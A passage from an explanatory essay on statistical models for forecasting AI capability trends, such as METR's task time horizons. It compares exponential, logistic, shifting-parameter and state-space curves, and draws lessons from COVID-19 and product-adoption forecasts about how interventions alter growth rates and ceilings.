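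That simplified version doesn't match METR's trend very well. Each S-curve's proportional growth rate only falls, so their product would bend downwards throughout on a log chart, whereas METR's trend became steeper in 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can steepen because the 1 inside the brackets keeps the reasoning factor at 1, where it contributes no growth, until reasoning models appear. The factor then adds its own growth to that of base ability.

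In its original study, METR considered the similar possibility that training models to act as agents had given a one-time boost from easy gains, after which growth would slow. METR thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate above the trend since 2019.

The two-part model has a mean squared error of 204, which is lower than the 340 of METR's exponential but far higher than the error of the single sigmoid. A variant in which both parts grow exponentially has an error of 2,875. Ge and colleagues take the gap between 204 and 2,875 as a sign that saturating growth is more plausible, but these errors are little evidence of which shape is right, because they fitted the two-part models to the probability of success on individual tasks and scored them in minutes afterwards. METR's exponential is nearly a special case of the exponential variant, with γ₂ close to zero, so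 the variant's error could be eight times higher only if it was fitted to minimise something else.

Ge and colleagues admit most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fitting methods differ, and note that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it and that their models have more parameters. They haven't validated the assumption that abilities multiply, and "reasoning" and "base" each combine several kinds of progress. They regard continued exponential growth as plausible, and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not offer a rigorous one of their own. In their view, whether growth stays exponential depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, which can't be predicted from the horizons.

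### What later models did to the curve

The single sigmoid's inflection date gives a rough upper limit on its ceiling. The curve reached half its ceiling on 6 June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, so it was above half by GPT-5's release. Its average squared error over 15 models is 27, so it misses none of them by more than about 20 minutes. The ceiling is therefore at most a little over twice GPT-5's horizon.

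Checking the sigmoid against newer models requires comparing results from two task suites. METR used its original suite for models up to November 2025, when the last model in Ge and colleagues' data came out, and its expanded suite for all later ones. GPT-5 has a value on both, so it can link them. In Lee's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours against GPT-5's 3, but the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that result alone isn't decisive. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is at least five times GPT-5's level and more than double the sigmoid's ceiling.

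Later AI models refute that curve and also count against the two-part model. The two-part model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would have been 2.4 times GPT-5's by May 2026. METR added Mythos to its chart that month with a horizon more than five times GPT-5's.

The two-part model also has a ceiling. On 6 June 2026, the fitted reasoning curve is at half its maximum and the base curve is above half. The horizon can therefore at most quadruple after that date, to about 32 hours if the exponential passes through GPT-5's 3 hours. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about a working week, which would exceed that limit too, although this report is second-hand and based on different tasks.

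None of this rules out the idea that progress comes in waves that each level off. Its proponents can add a third S-curve to fit whatever happened in 2026. But the idea is hard to test because another curve can explain any overshoot after the fact. To forecast with it, they would have to state in advance when the current wave will end and how likely another one is.

The rise also doesn't seem to depend on measuring ability in human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated models' ability on a separate scale, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's horizons for models up to Mythos. The match may not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty climbs steeply with length beyond the current tasks, horizons will stall there even though ability keeps rising, and a logistic curve fitted to the horizons would have a ceiling at that point.

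None of this rules out a later plateau. Suppose Mythos's horizon is exactly 16 hours, the doubling time far below any ceiling is four months, and a month of work is 167 hours, as METR defines it. An exponential curve reaches one-month tasks in 13.5 months. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 320 hours reaches them in 17.5 months, and one with a ceiling of 150 hours never does. At 16 hours, the three curves have doubling times of 4.0, 4.2 and 4.5 months respectively, too close to distinguish with the available data.

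### Four shapes with the same fit

A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, makes this point with METR's own task results. Its author built a Bayesian model that estimates the ability of every AI, the difficulty of every task and the trend over time together. METR, by contrast, estimates each horizon first and then draws a line through them. The analysis uses results from the expanded suite for models up to GPT-5.2. Ability is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability is an exponential in minutes. The author tried four shapes and calculated when each would reach a 50% success rate on tasks of one month and of 125 years (a threshold relevant to forecasts of fully automated coding):

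| Ability over time | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about 6 points. After a commenter familiar with METR's methods pointed out that usable data go back to 2019, the author added the older models. The largest difference then shrank to about 3 points, although no smooth curve fit a bend around 2024 well. Leaving out single results is an easy test, because a model's other results stay in the fit and largely indicate its ability. A curve can predict the left-out results well and still be badly wrong two years ahead.

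The LessWrong curve also has a different saturating shape from the one that Ge and colleagues fitted. In their curve, the number of minutes levels off, so the curve stays nearly straight on a log chart until it is fairly close to its ceiling. In the LessWrong curve, ability levels off, so the curve bends much earlier on the same kind of chart. A forecaster who says that progress will follow a logistic curve has to say whether it applies to minutes or to ability.

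The power law can describe growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and the fit favours faster. This doesn't count against the saturating curve, because a power law that slowed down would have to do so gradually over the whole period, while a saturating curve can slow down just at the end. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

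The required success rate changes the forecast dates as much as the curve's shape does. With a straight line and an 80% success rate, the forecast date for one-month tasks is February 2029 if they are of average difficulty for their length, but October 2030 if they are chosen at random from tasks of that length. The second date is later because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, but the size of this effect is disputed. For the latest model in the comparison, the post's 80% horizon on random tasks was about 5 minutes, while METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. Many of the tasks had only estimated human times, so he suspected that the post had counted errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. The post's author agrees that the intervals are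 too narrow, since the model treats human times as exactly known.

Newer results suggest earlier dates. If Astra's horizon is a working week and the doubling time is 3.6 months, as The Information reported, models would reach one-month tasks about seven months later, before the mean date for any of the four shapes. But these results don't rule out a curve that levels off between a working week and a month.

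For the three shapes that keep rising, every interval for one-month tasks ends by May 2029. A forecaster who accepts this set of curves will therefore give one-month tasks by the end of 2029 a probability about equal to the combined weight of those three shapes, which is 90% if the saturating curve has a weight of 10% and 60% if it has a weight of 40%. The author leaves the weights to each forecaster's prior beliefs because the data barely favour one shape over another.

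## Letting the growth rate or the ceiling change

A logistic curve with fixed parameters has no place for an intervention. A shifting-parameter model makes room for one by letting the growth rate, the ceiling or both depend on time:

y' = r(t) y (1 − y/K(t))

In the simplest case, r and K are constant until a date s and then jump to new values, r₂ and K₂. The series itself should not jump, because an intervention does not undo the progress already made. The forecaster therefore calculates the level y(s) from the old curve and starts a new logistic curve there:

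y(t) = K₂ / (1 + (K₂/y(s) − 1) e^(−r₂(t − s))) for t ≥ s

At t = s the exponential equals 1, so the formula returns y(s) and the two pieces meet. A later change restarts the curve in the same way.

### Halving the rate and halving the ceiling

Suppose a series starts at 1, with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate r of ln 2 per four months. After 12 months it reaches 100/(1 + 99/8), or about 7.5. An intervention then halves either the growth rate or the ceiling.

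| Month | No change | Growth rate halved | Ceiling halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| 24 | 39.3 | 18.6 | 29.2 |
| 36 | 83.8 | 39.3 | 45.9 |
| 48 | 97.6 | 64.6 | 49.5 |

After six months, halving the growth rate has lowered the series by 36%, while halving the ceiling has lowered it by only 11%. Just before the change, the proportional growth rate is 0.925r. Halving r cuts it to 0.46r, while halving K cuts it only to 0.85r. A lower ceiling has little effect while the series is far below it. Had the ceiling fallen at month 0, with the series at 1, the series would have been just 6% lower a year later. From about month 40, however, the halved ceiling lowers the series more than the halved growth rate does, so ranking the two policies by their first-year effects gives the wrong order for the long run.

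A raised ceiling is even harder to detect. Doubling the ceiling to 200 at month 12 would put the series at 19.8 by month 18, only 6% above the unchanged curve.

The equation also has an exact solution when r and K vary gradually, because 1/y obeys a linear equation. If R(t) is the growth rate added up from 0 to t, then

y(t) = e^(R(t)) / (1/y₀ + ∫₀ᵗ r(τ) e^(R(τ)) / K(τ) dτ)

The ceiling appears only in the integral. In the example without a change, 1/y₀ is 1 and the integral is 0.07 at month 12 and 0.63 at month 24, so the ceiling has little effect in the first year but a large effect in the second.

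When the ceiling is constant, the level depends only on the growth rate added up over time. Twelve months at half the rate count as six months at the full rate, so the slowed series reaches 18.6 at month 24, the same level the unchanged series reaches at month 18. If the rate instead falls steadily to half over the first six of those months, the series reaches 22.9 at month 24, the same as if the rate had halved suddenly three months later.

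### A ceiling below the current level

If K drops below y, the bracket turns negative and the curve falls. Cutting the ceiling to 30 at month 24, when the series stands at 39.3, would bring it down to 34.0 in four months and 30.9 in a year. This is reasonable for bacteria that have lost part of their food supply, but a series of record scores can't fall, because a later, lower score doesn't replace the record. Similarly, the size of the largest training run to date would not fall if a treaty banned further runs of that size.

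For such a series, the forecaster can replace the bracket with zero whenever it would be negative, which keeps the curve flat. But every ceiling at or below 39.3 produces the same flat line, so the forecaster can't tell from the records how strict the limit is. Measuring that requires a series that can fall, such as the largest run started in each quarter.

### What "halving the growth rate" means

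In the equation above, halving r leaves the ceiling at 100. This is partly a matter of notation. Tyre, in *Rethinking the logistic model*, points out that Verhulst originally wrote

y'/y = r − αy

where α is the amount by which each unit already present reduces growth. The ceiling is r/α, so halving r and keeping α also halves the ceiling. In the example, the series would then stand at 11.4 at month 18 and 16.6 at month 24, and would level off at 50.

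A third version makes the growth rate depend on the date. Di Crescenzo, Paraggio and Torres-Ruiz (2024), in *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern*, start from the Richards curve, a generalisation of the logistic whose inflection point need not be at half the ceiling. They write its growth rate as a declining function of time and add a boost from a switching date onwards, the shape of which the user has to choose. Their motivating example is a government that supports new oil exploration once output has fallen below a threshold. The curve stays continuous and ends at a higher ceiling, because the extra growth multiplies every later level.

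Halving a date-dependent growth rate therefore lowers the ceiling too. In the running example, the series would reach 11.8 at month 18 and 17.1 at month 24, but it would level off at √(7.5 × 100), or about 27. "The growth rate halves" can lead to a final level of 100, 50 or 27, although the three versions differ by only a few per cent after six months. The forecaster has to choose between them based on why growth slows. If growth slows because electricity runs short, the growth rate depends on how much computing power is already running, and a policy that only delays construction doesn't change the ceiling. If growth would fade by a certain date anyway, as when a funding programme ends, the series never makes up the growth lost in the meantime.

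### Ceilings that rise

Technology can raise the ceiling while a series is still growing towards it. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, let the ceiling follow its own logistic curve, as new inventions spread and lift the limit. With a single rise, it has the form

K(t) = K₁ + K₂ / (1 + e^(−a(t − t_K)))

K₁ is the old ceiling, K₂ the amount added, a the speed of the rise and t_K its midpoint. The user chooses the number of rises. With one rise, the model has six parameters to fit: these four, the growth rate and the starting level. Meyer and Ausubel tried the model on the populations of England and Japan. Turner and co-workers had used a similar rising ceiling in 1969 for the American population, according to *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (Karim, Bhagat and Bhowmick, 2021).

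The time-varying extended logistic has a simpler ceiling:

K(t) = 1 − d e^(−ct)

The ceiling starts at 1 − d, as a share of its final value, and closes the gap to that value at a constant proportional rate, c. If d is 0.5 and the gap halves every year, the ceiling is at 50% of its final value at the start, 75% after one year and 87.5% after two. The user has to express the series as a share of the final level or estimate that level as well. Trappey and Wu applied this model to 22 series on electronic products in 2008, according to a review by Karim and colleagues. The model suits a product whose potential market widens quickly after launch, but not an intervention in the third year, because the ceiling always moves fastest at the start.

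### Adding several logistic curves

Another approach leaves each ceiling fixed and adds a new curve for each wave of growth. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, describes the version with two waves, which may overlap or follow one another:

y(t) = K₁ / (1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂ / (1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂)))

This model also has six parameters. *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* (Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel, 1996) fitted it to England's population from 1541 to 1975. The first curve has a ceiling of 5 million and a midpoint in 1540. The second adds 48 million and has its midpoint in 1892. The paper interprets the 5 million as the limit under medieval technology and the increase as the effect of industry. For Japan, which took up Western technology after 1860, it found a base of 33 million and an addition of 103 million.

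The English fit looks convincing in hindsight, but a forecaster in 1700 would have had no reason to add the second curve. It had contributed only about 0.3 million of its eventual 48 million by then, and the population appeared to be levelling off at around 5 million. By 1975 the two curves together stood at 48 million, about nine times their level in 1700.

### A piecewise logistic with automatic changes

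Forecasters who don't know when the growth rate changed can let software look for the dates. Facebook (2017) released a package called Prophet that fits a straight or logistic trend in pieces and picks the dates of change, or changepoints, from the data. Prophet's documentation refers to Taylor and Letham's *Forecasting at scale* (2018) for the method. After the j-th changepoint, the logistic trend is

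y(t) = C(t) / (1 + e^(−k_j(t − m_j)))

Here k_j is the current growth rate and C(t) is the ceiling, which the package calls capacity. The offset m_j shifts the curve sideways at each changepoint so that the pieces meet. The software allows changepoints at many dates, but a prior distribution on the rate changes keeps most of those changes near zero. The user chooses how tight this prior is. A tight prior gives something close to an ordinary logistic curve, while a loose one lets the trend follow small fluctuations in the data.

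The user enters the ceiling for every past and future date, rather than having the package estimate it. This avoids a badly estimated ceiling but makes the long-run forecast depend directly on the values entered. Because C(t) multiplies the whole expression, halving the ceiling at month 12 in the running example would drop the trend from 7.5 to 3.7 overnight. To represent a lowered ceiling without this drop, the forecaster has to restart the curve from y(s), as in the formula at the start of this section.

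By default, Prophet looks for changepoints only in the first 80% of the history. In a two-year series, it would miss an intervention in the last five months unless the user added the date. According to its documentation, Prophet also works best with strong seasonal effects and several seasons of data, both of which the AI series lack.

### A trend that changes a little at every step

State-space models don't need changepoints, because they let the slope drift from one observation to the next. Harvey and Kattuman developed one for epidemics in 2020, and Ashby, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting epidemic trajectories*, turned it into a software package. It starts from the Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose proportional growth rate, g, declines exponentially. The logarithm of g is then a straight line, and the model allows that line to bend:

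ln g_t = δ_t + ε_t

δ_t = δ_(t−1) + γ_(t−1)

γ_t = γ_(t−1) + ζ_t

Here δ is the level of the line, γ is its slope, ε is noise in the data and ζ is a random change in the slope. An algorithm called the Kalman filter predicts the next observation, compares the prediction with the actual value and corrects the level and slope by a share of the error. That share depends on q, the variance of ζ divided by the variance of ε. Software can estimate q, but for coronavirus data Ashby and colleagues chose it using experience and judgement.

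The choice of q determines how soon an intervention shows up in the estimated growth rate. Suppose a forecaster applies the last two equations to the logarithm of an AI series, so that γ is the growth rate, and that rate suddenly changes. Once the filter has reached a steady state, its estimate takes about 14 observations to move halfway to the new rate if q is 0.0001, four if q is 0.01 and one if q is 1. With one new record every three months, that means three and a half years, one year or three months.

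A larger q makes the estimated growth rate respond faster to real changes, but also makes it more sensitive to errors in the newest value. If the series doubles every four months and the newest value is 20% too low, the estimated doubling time rises to 5.0 months when q is 1, but only to 4.1 months when q is 0.01.

The original Gompertz version is awkward for AI records. It uses the logarithm of each period's increase, which is undefined for a period without a new record. It also implies a ceiling whenever γ is negative, and that ceiling is extremely sensitive to γ. If a series grows by 17.3% a month, its implied ceiling is 5.6 times the current level when γ is −0.10 a month, 32 times when γ is −0.05 and about 5,700 times when γ is −0.02.

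When a new epidemic wave begins, γ can turn positive, and the forecast then never peaks. Ashby and colleagues therefore restart the case count near zero and set γ to zero, so the new wave begins as exponential growth. Their reason is that an epidemic forecast must include a future peak, a requirement that doesn't apply to forecasts of AI capability.

### What the models assume about the future

Each family can describe a change that has already happened. None can derive the next one from the series. After the last data point, the forecast depends on these choices:

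| Model | What the user supplies | What happens after the last data point |
|---|---|---|
| Rising logistic ceiling | Number of rises | The fitted rises finish and no new one begins |
| Time-varying extended logistic | An exponential path for the ceiling | The ceiling keeps approaching its final value |
| Sum of logistic curves | Number of curves | The fitted curves finish and no new one begins |
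| Piecewise logistic | Ceiling for every date, strength of the prior | The last rate continues, with random changes around it |
| State-space Gompertz | q, or a method to estimate it, and restart dates | The last slope continues, with a widening interval |

The piecewise logistic model simulates random future changes in the growth rate, with about the same frequency and average size as past changes. This widens the forecast interval but leaves the central forecast at the latest rate. The approach would be reasonable if interventions occurred at random, but a treaty under negotiation has a text and a proposed date. A series that has never been subject to a treaty also contains no information about the treaty's likely effect.

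Marchetti and colleagues looked for a pattern in the waves of growth. They fitted a sum of overlapping logistic curves, tied to long economic cycles, to the American population, and then drew a larger logistic curve through the midpoints of the smaller ones. The larger curve levels off at about 390 million people around 2100. They call drawing it a trick that has worked in hindsight elsewhere, and concede that their method "does not say what will come next" and that other sums fit the American data equally well.

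### Overfitting and the trade-off between r and K

Allowing the growth rate r and the ceiling K to change once, at an unknown date, raises the number of parameters from three to six. If only three observations come after the change, the new rate, the new ceiling and the date can often be adjusted so that the curve passes through all three exactly, which leaves no later data to check the fit against. Marchetti and colleagues describe the same problem in earlier population studies. When logistic curves stopped fitting, mathematicians invented more and more general curves, which became as complicated as polynomials and still couldn't predict.

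Even when the date of the change is known and the data before it have no noise, r and K are hard to separate, because a higher rate can offset a lower ceiling. In the running example, one series' ceiling fell to 50 at month 12. A forecaster knows that series' levels at months 12 and 18 exactly but measures month 24 with an error, and solves for the new rate and ceiling.

| Error at month 24 | Fitted growth rate (% of true rate) | Fitted ceiling (true value 50) |
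|---|---|---|
| −20% | 138 | 27 |
| −10% | 115 | 35 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| +10% | 89 | 83 |
| +20% | 81 | 220 |

With an error of +20%, the forecaster would conclude that the intervention had slowed growth by a fifth and more than doubled the ceiling, when it had actually halved the ceiling and left the growth rate unchanged.

The same compensation can hide the shape of the curve. In *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, Liu, Maini and Baker (2025) generated noisy data from a Richards curve with a growth rate of 0.225 per hour and a ceiling of 2,381. An ordinary logistic curve fitted the data just as well, with a growth rate of 0.291 per hour and a ceiling of 2,605. Assuming the wrong shape made the estimated growth rate 29% too high, even though the data ran until growth levelled off.

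Letting only one parameter change is usually safer. The forecaster can take the date from the policy's text and choose the parameter based on what the policy does. Karim and colleagues developed a check that can help show whether that choice was right. They hold the model's form fixed, estimate a parameter separately for each short interval and look for a pattern over time. Suppose the forecaster wrongly keeps the ceiling at 100 in the example where it fell to 50. The estimated growth rate is then 87% of its old value in months 12 to 18, 70% in months 18 to 24 and 46% in months 24 to 30. If the policy had halved the growth rate, the estimates would have been 50% in every interval, so the steady decline suggests that the ceiling changed instead.

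This check takes time and good data. A 13% lower growth rate and a 50% lower ceiling would be hard to tell apart in the first six months. Either would bring the series to the same level at month 18, and at month 15 the two curves would differ by just over 1%. By month 24, the series would reach 32.9 with the lower growth rate and 29.2 with the lower ceiling, a gap that is still small next to METR's factor-of-two errors.

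### Learning from a deliberate disturbance

An intervention can also supply information, because it shows how the system behaves under different conditions. Liu and colleagues worked out when this helps in the case of a growing cell culture. Their logistic equation includes a death rate, δ:

y' = ry(1 − y/K) − δy

The growth curve depends only on r − δ and r/K, so a culture with r = 0.45 and δ = 0.15 per hour and K = 3,900 cells per square millimetre grows exactly as it would with r = 0.30, no deaths and K = 2,600. No amount of data from an undisturbed culture can distinguish the two cases.

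Now suppose the experimenter removes some nutrients and lowers K by a known amount, u, for a few hours. The data from those hours reveal r/(K − u). If a is the ratio r/K before the cut and b the ratio during it, then

K = bu / (b − a)

Once K is known, r and δ follow. Liu and colleagues simulated this with 100 evenly spaced measurements over 25 hours, starting from 100 cells per square millimetre and adding noise with a standard deviation of 20. They counted a parameter as identifiable only if its 95% confidence interval was finite and its likelihood had a single highest point.

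A cut of 50, about 1% of K, was too weak, because the data with and without it were so alike that a change in one parameter could still offset a change in another. A cut of 200, lasting ten hours from hour 10, made all three parameters identifiable, and a cut of 400 gave narrower intervals. The same cut at the start of the experiment failed because the ceiling hardly affects a small population. A very brief cut left too few measurements under the new conditions, and a very long one left too few under the old conditions.

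The simulated population responds strongly to K from about hour 13, when it has reached roughly two thirds of its effective ceiling of 2,600. Liu and colleagues suggest that the disturbance should cover about half of the period of strong response. For a cut of 1,200, they found two good windows, from hour 6.3 to 18.7 and from hour 19.5 to the end.

Whether a disturbance helps also depends on which parameter it changes and how. Raising r by 0.02 an hour for ten hours worked. Adding a toxin that raised the death rate by a fixed amount revealed nothing at any dose, because it lowered r − δ by that amount whatever the values of r and δ were. A proportional cut in K failed for a similar reason, since halving K always doubles r/K and the experimenter could have calculated that without doing the experiment.

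Most AI interventions don't meet these conditions because their size is unknown. An export control has a known date, but the forecaster is trying to find out how far it lowers the growth rate or the ceiling. Liu and colleagues warn that an unknown size adds another parameter to estimate, which cancels the gain, and they suggest first testing the disturbance on a system whose behaviour is known. A complete pause has a known size because it sets the growth rate to zero. But the series is then flat whatever the ceiling K is, and if nothing else changes, it later resumes the old curve with a delay, so the pause provides no information about K.

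It would be more informative if a grid operator withheld a stated number of gigawatts from data centres for a year when electricity was already slowing their growth. But Liu and colleagues chose their windows by assuming true values for the parameters, which they call a key limitation of their method. A forecaster who doesn't know how near an AI series is to its ceiling can't tell whether a disturbance today would come too early to reveal that ceiling.

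## How these models have forecast epidemics and technologies

A forecaster who doesn't know where an AI series stands on its growth curve can still check how such curves have done on series whose outcome is now known. Epidemiologists, market researchers and oil analysts have fitted them for decades, often while governments were changing policy. Many of their studies fit a curve to a completed history. Others run a backtest, in which the researcher hides the last part of a known series and predicts it from the rest. Only a few researchers published forecasts before the outcome was known, and several of them were badly wrong.

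### COVID-19 forecasts made before the outcome

In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October, with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues cite it as one of many failed S-curve forecasts. By September 2021, when they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

The forecast ceiling of 14 million infections is about 0.2% of the world's population, which is the only firm upper limit. The ceiling must therefore have come from the shape of the early data, which reflected the restrictions and habits of the time. Sandberg and colleagues partly blame government failures and the second and third waves that the models left out. They also mention a data scientist whose curve fitted American cases very well at first in April 2020 and then failed. S-curves fitted the Chinese outbreaks well, but only in retrospect.

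Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) were more careful in *Predictability*. They used official Spanish counts up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools and universities had closed, and calculated a 26% chance that the lockdown would make active cases peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow the epidemic. Active cases peaked around 18 April.

This outcome doesn't show that 26% was too low. The forecast assumed that the first lockdown would continue unchanged, but on 30 March, the day after the last data point, Spain closed all non-essential businesses. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have played an important role. Once a government intervenes again, nobody can observe what would have happened without the new measure or score the earlier forecast fairly. Anyone who forecasts AI progress under a treaty that governments then tighten will have the same problem.

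Their model also explains why the data could not settle the question. People who could catch the disease enter confinement at a daily rate q. They leave it at a daily rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. In the long run a share p/(p + q) of them is outside confinement, and the growth rate of active cases falls from β − m to

β p/(p + q) − m

Here β is the rate of infection and m is the rate at which infected people recover or die. If the result is negative, cases peak and decline, but if it is positive, they grow until the disease runs out of people to infect.

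The median estimates from the Spanish data were β = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and m = 0.021 per day. With these values, the doubling time rises from 1.7 days to 31, but growth never stops on its own. If p were 0.003 and everything else stayed the same, cases would eventually peak. The two epidemics differ by 6% after 18 days of confinement and by a factor of two after 60 days.

Both curves bend visibly in those 18 days, so the bend is not evidence of a coming peak. Logistic and Gompertz curves always level off, so, as Castro and colleagues point out, they can't represent an epidemic that slows without stopping. A forecaster who fits one has already assumed that the epidemic will stop. Similarly, an AI series that slows after an intervention may be settling into a slower exponential, but a logistic fit will still give it a ceiling.

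Castro and colleagues tested whether poor data were to blame by generating error-free data from their own model, using values for which the lockdown fails. When they fitted the model to the growing phase, it still gave a wide range of possible futures and a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed. Because the fit allowed for measurement errors of unknown size, this result concerns what a forecaster could reasonably conclude, not what perfect data contain. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range.

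Forecasts improved less than one might expect once the peak had passed. Actual counts diverged from the most likely forecast about two weeks after the last data point. With data up to 9 May, the estimated date when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October.

In the dynamic Gompertz model of Ashby and colleagues, the date of a peak is sensitive to how quickly growth slows. Suppose total cases are growing by 10% a day. If that growth rate shrinks by 5% a day, new cases will peak in 14 days. If it shrinks by 3% a day, they will peak in 40 days, and at 2%, in 80 days. A forecaster would have to measure the daily change in the growth rate to within a percentage point or so to date the peak even roughly. Ashby and colleagues designed their software for short horizons.

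### Fitting the German restrictions

Studies of an intervention's effects usually rely on data from well after it. *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) used daily German case reports up to 21 April 2020. In its model, the growth rate of infections is the spreading rate minus the recovery rate. The model lets the spreading rate change three times, because the government had tightened restrictions in three steps.

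| Intervention | Estimated change (95% interval) | Daily growth before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of large events, around 9 March | 6 March (2–9 March) | 30% → 12% |
| Closure of schools and many shops, 16 March | 15 March (13–17 March) | 12% → 2% |
| Contact ban, 23 March | 23 March (20–25 March) | 2% → −3% |

Infections first doubled every two and a half days, then every six, then every 35, and finally halved every 23 days. If the government had stopped after the second step, the epidemic would have kept growing, but slowly.

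The estimated dates closely match those of the policies, partly because of the model's assumptions. Dehning and colleagues chose priors that placed the changes around 9, 16 and 23 March, and the data moved the estimates by three days at most. Wider priors gave consistent results, which makes the dates more credible.

The number of changes is less certain. The researchers scored each version of the model on how well it predicted observations left out of the fit, where a lower score is better. The version with no changes scored 927, and those with one, two and three changes scored 819, 796 and 787. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than its standard error, because a model with two changes can stretch out the second one to cover part of the third.

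A match in dates also does not establish what caused the change. The first estimated change comes three days before the cancellations, though the interval just reaches 9 March. Dehning and colleagues mention increased public awareness alongside the policy, and some people may well have become cautious before the government acted. *Change points in the spread of COVID-19 question the effectiveness of nonpharmaceutical interventions in Germany* (2020) drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same type of analysis.

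Part of the work by Dehning and colleagues was a real forecast. On 1 April they reported the first two changes in growth and predicted a third from the contact ban, which had begun nine days earlier. Infections took about 11 days to appear in the case reports, so the reports showed almost none of the ban's effect. The researchers could predict this change because they knew the policy and its date and had already measured the effects of two similar policies. Later data confirmed that growth had changed at about the expected time, though this is easier to predict than the number of cases.

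Case numbers were much harder to predict, because small differences in the timing and strength of interventions have large effects while cases are growing fast. In one set of simulations, moving a strict intervention forward or back by five days changed the total number of cases more than threefold. Dehning and colleagues conclude that even two-week forecasts depend heavily on how much people have recently changed their behaviour. Longer forecasts require assumptions about how people will behave in the future.

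In *Generalized logistic model with time-varying parameters to analyze COVID-19 outbreak data*, Gounane, Bakkas and colleagues (2024) applied a model with shifting parameters to countries that had been through two waves. Each parameter moves along its own logistic curve from an extreme value that describes the first wave to one that describes the second. This conveniently summarises a history that includes new policies and changes in behaviour, but a forecaster between the waves has little or no data on the second set of values. A close fit to both waves is therefore not evidence that anyone could have predicted the second from the first.

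### Choosing a curve for a new product

Product markets offer better tests, because researchers can run the same backtest on many completed series. In *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) compared 17 models on 25 series of telephone penetration from 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and predicted the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz curve and the local logistic, which restarts from the latest observation, did significantly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic.

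However, nobody could have known in advance that a simple curve would suit a particular country. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam divided 29 models into three classes by how early the inflection point comes. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model. They suggest combining the forecasts of several models, since combined forecasts tended to do better than individual ones.

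The exponential and logistic curves compared earlier show the benefit of combining forecasts. After two years they stood at 320% and 77% of the ceiling, and averaging their logarithms gives 157%. This combined forecast is off by a factor of about two whichever curve turns out to be right, while choosing the wrong curve puts the forecast off by a factor of about four. Combining doesn't help when all the models share the same error, such as a ceiling that is too low.

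Trappey and Wu (2008), in *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models*, report that a logistic curve with a ceiling that varies over time is 70% better than the simple logistic and the Gompertz. They used 22 Taiwanese series on products such as televisions, digital cameras and broadband, with 14 to 35 observations each, and held back the last four or five observations in each series. Karim and colleagues repeat the result as "70% better performance".

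The 70% figure is the share of products for which the time-varying model had the smallest forecast error (13 out of 18), not the amount by which it reduced the errors. The software could not find a best fit for the other four of the original 22 series, because sales had grown in almost a straight line or had jumped. Counting those as failures lowers the share to 59%. Trappey and Wu consider four failures acceptable, and note that half of Meade and Islam's data sets had similar problems.

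A count of wins also doesn't show how large each one was. Of the 12 sales series that the model could fit, it had the smallest error on seven, typically about a quarter below the best rival's. On the other five, its error was two to eight times the best rival's. For one type of wireless network equipment, it beat the Gompertz by only 1.5%. If it had lost on that series, it would have beaten the Gompertz on 12 of 18 products instead of 13, and the p-value of Trappey and Wu's test would have risen from 0.048 to 0.12.

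The test was not a clean backtest either. The user has to set a ceiling for the two simpler curves. For the sales series, Trappey and Wu tried ceilings of 1.5, 3 and 5 times total sales up to the second quarter of 2007, the last quarter they had held back. They then compared the time-varying model with the simpler curves at whichever ceiling gave the smallest forecast error. This hindsight helped the simpler curves, but trying only three widely spaced ceilings may have hurt them.

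The results are better evidence of how much a wrong ceiling costs. For ADSL, a type of broadband that uses telephone lines, the forecast errors in percentage points of market penetration were:

| Ceiling supplied by the user | Simple logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.3 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 3.5 |

The time-varying model, which estimates its own ceiling, had an error of 1.5 points. For the simple logistic, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 30% reduced the error by 21 points, more than switching to the Gompertz would have at any of the three ceilings. For colour televisions, the ceiling was obvious because nearly every household already owned one, and all three models were within half a percentage point.

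When a product is too new for its sales to show a ceiling, forecasters can use the histories of older products. *Forecasting New Product Life Cycle Curves* analyses orders for about four million units of 170 Dell computer products. Fourth-order polynomials, which are flexible enough to follow most bumps in the data, fitted past orders best, but simple triangles and trapezoids based on groups of products with similar histories gave the best forecasts. This method relied on Dell's record of many products' rise and decline, and no comparable record exists for AI treaties.

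### Peak oil and the moving ceiling

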